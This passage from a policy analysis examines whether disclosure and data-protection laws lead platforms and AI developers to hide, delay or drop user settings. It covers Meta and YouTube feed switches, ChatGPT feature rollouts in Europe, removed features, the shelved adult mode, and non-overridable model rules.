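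These withdrawals are the clearest examples among the large platforms of the mechanism that view one describes. Political ads probably earned both companies little compared with their other advertising, and a mistake could be expensive, so an added legal cost would be enough to change the decision to sell them. But the comparison with user settings is loose, because the companies withdrew something they sold to campaigns and did not reduce anyone's control over a feed. A platform is also much more likely to miss a political ad than to misdescribe a chronological feed, because it has to sort millions of ads from strangers but writes the description of its own feed once.

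### Withdrawing an option, hiding it or making it worse

In these cases, companies limited choice in three ways, which the law treats differently. A company can withdraw an option, as Google and Meta did with political ads. It can keep the option but hide it, as Meta did on Facebook's home page. Or it can offer a version that few people would want, such as YouTube's blank home page or an Instagram feed without direct access to messages.

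Article 38 forbids the largest platforms from using the first response where they profile users. Article 27(3) and the ban on deceptive design restrict the second, but no clear rule forbids the third. EDRi argues that YouTube's blank home page breaches Article 38 because it contains no recommendations at all. That argument is plausible but untested, and it would not apply to a page of dull recommendations. A company that wants people to keep using its profiled feed can therefore comply with each new rule and find another way to discourage them from switching.

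It may want that for reasons that have little to do with legal work. In both complaints, the complainants infer that a profiled feed holds people's attention longer and so sells more advertising. An experiment by Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, supports the claim about attention. During the 2020 US election campaign, they moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, and those users spent substantially less time on both platforms.

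Concern about lost revenue explains Meta's and YouTube's designs better than the burden of disclosure does. A company worried about the burden of explaining its options would write as little as it could, and would not much mind if people used the options it had already described. A company worried about revenue would explain freely, since few people read explanations, and would try to keep people on the profitable feed. Meta published long explanations but made the switch hard to find. YouTube made profiling much harder to turn off than to turn back on, even though turning it off is no harder to explain.

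The Dutch launch is further evidence of this. By January 2026 Meta had built a lasting and visible switch for one country, so it had already done most of the engineering work needed to offer it elsewhere. Yet other Europeans were still waiting in March, and Fabbri's account, which dates from July at the earliest, describes the rest of the EU as still having the old version. Legal strategy could explain some of this. A company contesting the ruling might not want to act as though it were right, and Meta maintains that the Commission and regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions.

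Before the ruling, Instagram had a direct switch on the iPhone home page and a hidden one on Android. Neither revenue nor disclosure explains the difference, because Android users also see ads and the explanation would have been the same for both versions. Separate teams may simply have built them differently.

Companies lost sales by withdrawing political ads, so the legal burden explains their decision better than revenue does. In the EU, that burden combined disclosure duties with limits on targeting, while in Canada it was closer to disclosure alone.

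### How many people choose a feed without profiling?

The size of the revenue motive depends on *q*, the share of users who switch profiling off, and there seem to be no reliable public figures for it. The Commission apparently had none either. According to Fabbri, in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a recommender system without profiling or change other settings. The largest platforms had by then been required to offer such a system for two years.

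The share of users who would leave the profiled feed if the switch were visible and lasting is unknown, but it matters to both Meta and campaigners. If only one in a hundred would leave, hiding the switch protects very little revenue, and campaigners have won a right that few people exercise. If one in five would leave, Meta's resistance is easy to understand. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control at all.

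Usage figures from before 2026 would be a poor measure of demand for the chronological feed, because the option was hidden and reset itself. Meta could now get a better estimate by comparing how many Dutch users chose that feed before and after 6 January 2026, with Belgium, where the Dutch orders do not apply, as a check on other changes over the same months. The 4% of Dutch users who got the new switch late would make a second comparison group, provided Meta picked them at random. Meta presumably has all the data needed for both comparisons.

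## Which settings AI developers released, delayed or dropped

If disclosure duties discourage steerability, we should expect AI developers to release settings later, or not at all, in places with more of those duties. The EU is the obvious place to check, because the GDPR, the AI Act and the DSA all apply there. The most detailed public record from a developer is OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which give dates for features since December 2022 and often name the countries where a feature was released later.

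In the table, "Europe" means the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and usually Switzerland and the UK. "No exclusion" means the company announced no regional exception.

| Feature | Kind of steerability | First release | Europe | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT custom instructions | Instruction-based | 20 July 2023 | 21 August 2023 | More control over responses |
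| Saved memories | Data-based | 29 April 2024, for Plus subscribers | Excluded at first, with Korea | Less repetition for the user |
| Traits field | Instruction-based | 17 January 2025 | Weeks later | Easier customisation |
| Chat-history memory | Data-based | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025, off by default | More relevant responses |
| First four personalities | Instruction-based | 7 August 2025 | No exclusion | None given |
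| New style presets | Instruction-based | 12 November 2025 | No exclusion | Matching how people already steer |
| Warmth, enthusiasm, list and emoji controls | Instruction-based | 19 December 2025 | No exclusion | None given |
| Automatic memory updates | Data-based | 4 June 2026, US only | After the US, date unclear | Fewer outdated memories |
| Longer custom instructions | Instruction-based | 15 July 2026 | No exclusion | More room to customise |
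| Computer History | Data-based | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | Less re-explaining |
| Dots | Both | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Ongoing work between chats |
| Gemini's Personal Intelligence | Data-based | By September 2026 | Excluded, with Nigeria | Tailored help |
| Meta's Muse | Both | 8 September 2026 | Not available by 3 December | Always-on help |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | Both | 21 October 2026 | Not available by 3 December | Always-on help |

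The traits field let users describe the character they wanted ChatGPT to have. When the field launched, The Decoder's *OpenAI extends ChatGPT with a "traits" field for more personalized chats* reported that EU countries would get it in the coming weeks. TestingCatalog later listed it as available there.

Chat-history memory lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that OpenAI left Europe out of the April launch. Paying Europeans got the feature four weeks later but had to turn it on themselves, while paying users elsewhere received it automatically if they already had memory enabled. In June 2025, OpenAI gave free users a lighter version and again had only Europeans opt in.

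Computer History records what a user does in selected apps and websites on a Mac, so that ChatGPT can pick up where the user left off. It doesn't take screenshots, and it stays off until the user turns it on.

Dots are OpenAI agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do without asking, so dots involve both instructions and personal data. At launch, OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. It made dots available to them on 2 December, when it also added dots to the cheaper Plus plan. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) confirms the UK launch.

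Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reports that neither Meta's Muse nor Anthropic's Claude Duet had reached European consumers. At that point, Duet had been out for 43 days and Muse for 86. OpenAI took 64 days to bring dots to Europe, so Duet's absence means little yet, but Muse had already taken longer than dots did.

### Do data-based features wait longer?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has released all four instruction-based features in the table without excluding any region. The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT* also reports that the November presets went to all users. However, every data-based feature in the table from that period reached Europe late or has not been confirmed there.

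Before then, the difference is hard to see. Europeans waited 32 days in 2023 for custom instructions, a text box for the user's wishes, and 28 days in 2025 for a memory feature that read the user's entire chat history. OpenAI may have been unusually cautious in 2023 because Italy's data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline there for most of that April. Custom instructions also invited people to write about themselves, and OpenAI stored what they wrote.

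Some data-based features reached Europe without delay. OpenAI released automatic management of saved memories to paying users globally in October 2025, and better search of past chats in January 2026. Both improved a kind of memory that Europeans already had. Most of the delayed features gave the assistant a new source of information, such as old conversations or activity in other apps. Location sharing, from March 2026, is an exception because it gave ChatGPT access to a new kind of personal data, yet OpenAI announced it for all consumer plans with no regional exclusion. It is off by default, and OpenAI deletes the precise location after using it.

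### Why data protection is the likelier cause

When OpenAI held back chat-history memory in April 2025, the GDPR had applied for almost seven years. The AI Act's transparency duties and ChatGPT's designation under the DSA were both more than 15 months away. OpenAI could have been preparing for the AI Act and the DSA, but the GDPR is a simpler explanation for a four-week delay.

The European default also points to data protection. A company can meet a duty to explain a memory feature whether the feature starts on or off. The GDPR also requires protective defaults and a legal ground for processing personal data. Leaving the feature off until the user agrees helps with both of these requirements, but it doesn't reduce how much the company has to explain.

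The list of excluded countries is a third clue. Switzerland and the UK are outside the EU, so the DSA and the AI Act don't protect users there. But both have data protection laws much like the GDPR, and their users usually waited with EU users for data-based features. South Korea, where users waited for saved memories in 2024, also has a strict privacy law, and Nigeria has had a data protection act since 2023.

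In January 2025, OpenAI's list of places still waiting for the traits field included Switzerland but not the UK, and no difference between their privacy laws obviously explains why. Companies may keep a standard list of countries where they launch later, so a country's inclusion is weak evidence of any particular law's effect.

The GDPR itself contains duties to explain, so even if data protection law delayed the memory feature, some of that time may have gone into writing notices about what the feature stores. But the GDPR also requires a notice for a saved tone setting, and OpenAI released its tone settings in Europe without delay. The extra time for memory more plausibly went into questions that a tone setting hardly raises, such as whether the company may use old chats at all and how users can correct or erase what it infers from them.

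*The Compliance Trap in ChatGPT Dreaming V3*, a blog post about the June 2026 memory update, argues for the GDPR explanation more forcefully. It classifies automatic memory as profiling, which triggers many GDPR duties. According to the post, the features that make automatic memory convenient also create the legal risk, so a company cannot make memory more convenient without increasing that risk.

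The post supports its argument with *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a study of 80 ChatGPT users who obtained their data through the GDPR. ChatGPT had created 96% of their 2,050 stored memories without being asked. About half contained psychological content, such as the user's wishes, intentions or emotions. These figures help explain why a company's lawyers would spend longer on memory than on tone settings.

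However, the post's main example, that Europe blocked the June update, is weaker than it looks. OpenAI launched the update only in the United States and promised other countries access over the following weeks, so Canadian and Japanese users also had to wait. The post also concludes that automatic memory, as currently designed, cannot fully comply with any serious privacy law, partly because users cannot see what it stores, but the June update included a summary that users could read and edit. By December, OpenAI had also launched dots, which have their own memory, in Europe.

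Google may have another legal reason for caution. Its *Personal Intelligence* lets the Gemini assistant draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest technology companies, including Google and Meta, combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The rule concerns consent, so it would not support view one. It also can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in the UK or Nigeria. Users already choose whether to turn Personal Intelligence on and which apps to connect, so getting consent should not be the hardest part.

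All of this is inference, because the companies rarely say why they leave countries out. According to *The Compliance Trap in ChatGPT Dreaming V3*, when a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that Europeans were paying full price without the memory features, an administrator replied only that the feature was unavailable in the EU and Switzerland.

A better test of disclosure duties would compare what OpenAI offered before and after a new duty took effect. The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and between then and the end of October OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing any style setting in Europe. In that period it brought Computer History to Europe and, on 27 August, began letting users choose whether a temporary chat should use their memories and instructions. This is only weak evidence against view one, because the duty to tell users they are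 talking to an AI is general and gave OpenAI no reason to remove settings.

### Delayed features that add no settings

OpenAI also delayed features that don't let users adjust how the assistant behaves. If it delayed these for as long as the features that do, steerability probably didn't cause the delays.

| Feature | First release | Arrival in the EU | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and screen sharing in voice chats | 12 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 49 days |
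| Operator, an agent that uses websites | 21 February 2025, outside the US | 13 March 2025 | 20 days |
| File library | 23 March 2026 | By 14 May 2026 | At most 52 days |
| Control of a Windows computer | 29 May 2026 | Not announced by the end of October | Unknown |
| Publishing websites made with ChatGPT | 9 July 2026 | Not announced by the end of October | Unknown |
| Advertisements | 9 February 2026, in the US | Late August 2026 | About 28 weeks |

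The Operator dates come from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). The wait starts from the wider international release, so it excludes the time when only Americans had the product. The advertising date comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

Four of these six features have a known arrival date, and their waits ranged from 20 days to 28 weeks. The comparable waits for data-based features were 7 days for Computer History, 28 days for chat-history memory and 64 days for dots. On these figures, waits were no longer for features that let users steer the assistant than for features that don't.

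The comparison is rough. The table includes these six features because OpenAI delayed them, so it can't show what share of all features reaches Europe late. Most of them handle sensitive material, such as a user's camera, screen or files, so data protection rules could explain their delay. Duties about illegal content may better explain the delay to website publishing, because the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act impose them on companies that host users' public websites.

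Companies can also choose where to launch a feature first for commercial reasons. OpenAI launched its low-cost Go subscription in India and piloted group chats in New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It has offered its tools for connecting bank accounts only in the United States. Americans had to wait for Go and group chats, but that delay is not evidence that US law discourages either.

### Choices that OpenAI removed

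Unlike a delay, removing a setting takes a choice away from people who already use it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it presented the model as a simpler, single system that would switch automatically between quick and careful answers. Five days later, it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking and put the older GPT-4o back in the menu for paying users. The company expected most people to want Auto but thought "the additional control will be useful for some people".

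No law required the first decision or the reversal. A company can evidently prefer fewer options because it thinks a simple product is better, then change its mind when users object. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, after adding the style presets and the warmth control.

The presets come from the same interest in users' preferences. Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's applications business, wrote that some users want very direct, neutral answers while others want empathy, and that no single experience could be perfect for everyone. The Independent puts the number of users at 800 million, which is enough to make a preset worth offering even if only a minority want it.

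OpenAI has removed at least two personalities. It launched Monday on 1 April 2025 as a one-month surprise and ended it on schedule. It dropped Nerdy in March 2026 "to simplify options and improve response quality". Nerdy's removal seems to give view one little support. Simplifying options would fit that view, since fewer options mean fewer explanations, but OpenAI kept seven other styles and had documented a quality problem with Nerdy, the goblins. It also removed Nerdy everywhere, not just where disclosure duties were stricter.

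In a larger removal, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have built with their own standing instructions and files. It is replacing them with plugins, which can combine reusable instructions with connected apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) report that affected business customers could no longer create new custom GPTs from 26 October, except in workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

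Whether this reduces steerability depends on how well the replacement works. If a teacher can move her grading assistant to a plugin and keep editing it, she has lost little. If the migration drops some of her instructions, or the plugin is harder to change, she has less control than before. OpenAI has not cited a legal reason, and the planned change applies to all ChatGPT plans without distinguishing between countries. Because the removal is global, comparing countries can't reveal whether the motive was legal. A company might drop a feature worldwide for legal reasons to avoid maintaining separate versions.

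### Adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI announced adult mode, a setting that would have let adults have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI never released it, and it is the clearest case of an AI developer abandoning a planned setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) covers the project, relying largely on Financial Times reporting.

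When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the feature, he said the company would "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI first scheduled it for December 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 it postponed the feature with no new date. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

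The reports give several reasons:

- **The model.** OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on datasets that included it, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts, which proved hard to filter out.
- **Users' mental health.** The company's advisers warned that people could form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.
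- **The age check.** OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and its tests found that the system misclassified about one person in ten.
- **Staff objections.** Some employees could not see how the feature served the company's mission.
- **Money.** Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

If the age check's error rate were the same for teenagers as for adults, about 100 of every 1,000 teenagers could have used adult mode. The same share of adults would have been locked out until they proved their age another way.

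None of the reported reasons is a disclosure duty. The closest are the lawsuits, some of which include claims for failure to warn, and the US state laws that require age checks for explicit material. Age checks control who may use a feature, so they would remain a problem however well the developer explained the feature. California's companion chatbot law does require disclosures, but these would arguably have applied to ChatGPT even without adult mode. The law's limits on sexual content for minors are not disclosure duties.

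In the notation of the earlier sections, the investors thought the benefit *B* was small, and the engineers had found the cost of building the feature, *D*, higher than expected. OpenAI would then have had reason to drop the feature even if the legal surcharge *S* had been zero. View one predicts that legal costs will remove the least valuable options first, so adult mode should have been especially vulnerable to a burdensome disclosure duty, but no one is reported to have mentioned such a duty.

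A disclosure duty could still have played a part that the reports missed, because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, but it was probably a minor one. OpenAI could have written a warning about adult mode quickly, but after five months of trying it still had not made the feature safe enough to release. It also had other reasons to cut consumer projects at the time, and it closed its Sora video app the same week.

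### What developers will not let users change

Developers also limit steerability through rules that no setting can switch off. OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, rank instructions in a "chain of command". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that the rules at the top "cannot be overridden by developers or users". These include bans on certain harmful content. Instructions from businesses that build products on the model rank below them, and users' style settings and personas are mostly at the bottom. A user can make ChatGPT cynical, but that setting can't override a safety rule.

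Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Businesses can adjust Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the limits a business has set. A few firm rules for the most dangerous cases, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, apply regardless of instructions. Anthropic argues that predictable behaviour matters more than flexibility in these cases. Both companies justify their firmest limits by the harm a model could do, which would be a reason to keep them even if no law required developers to explain their settings.

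Companies can also change these limits without changing the settings menu. They do this partly through the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user types anything. Neumann and colleagues found that, within months, Anthropic changed Claude's system prompt from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it. A novelist's custom instructions could have stopped working even though the text box for them looked the same. Counting menu options would therefore not be enough to detect such a change in steerability.

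Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, though Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons for confidentiality, such as protecting trade secrets and making it harder for users to get around safety measures.

To find out what users would want, Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, some released by companies and others posted in public code repositories. They sorted the contents into seven topics, including the assistant's role, its communication style and its safety rules. They then used real examples to ask 109 survey participants which values mattered for each topic, whether they wanted to see the prompts, and how and when they would like to influence them.

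Of the participants, 89% wanted some transparency and 79% wanted some control. For transparency, 27% preferred to see the full text and 23% a summary. For control, 20% preferred to state their own preferences, 15% to choose from preset options and 14% to let the system adapt automatically. Only 8% wanted to edit the prompt without restriction. The most popular places for these controls were the settings menu (47%) and a set-up step at first use (38%).

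The sample was small and keen on AI, with 44% using it at least once a day. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way on the 79% figure, and the gaps between the three most popular kinds of control would be too small to rank them reliably. The broad preference for limited control is clearer. ChatGPT already offers the three most popular kinds, through custom instructions, style presets and memory.

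The survey therefore suggests that OpenAI loses few users by refusing to let them rewrite everything. It doesn't measure how much users value the options they do have, because respondents can say they want a control without giving anything up for it. To decide whether a setting justifies the legal work, a developer would need to know how many people would use it, or would leave for a rival that offered it.
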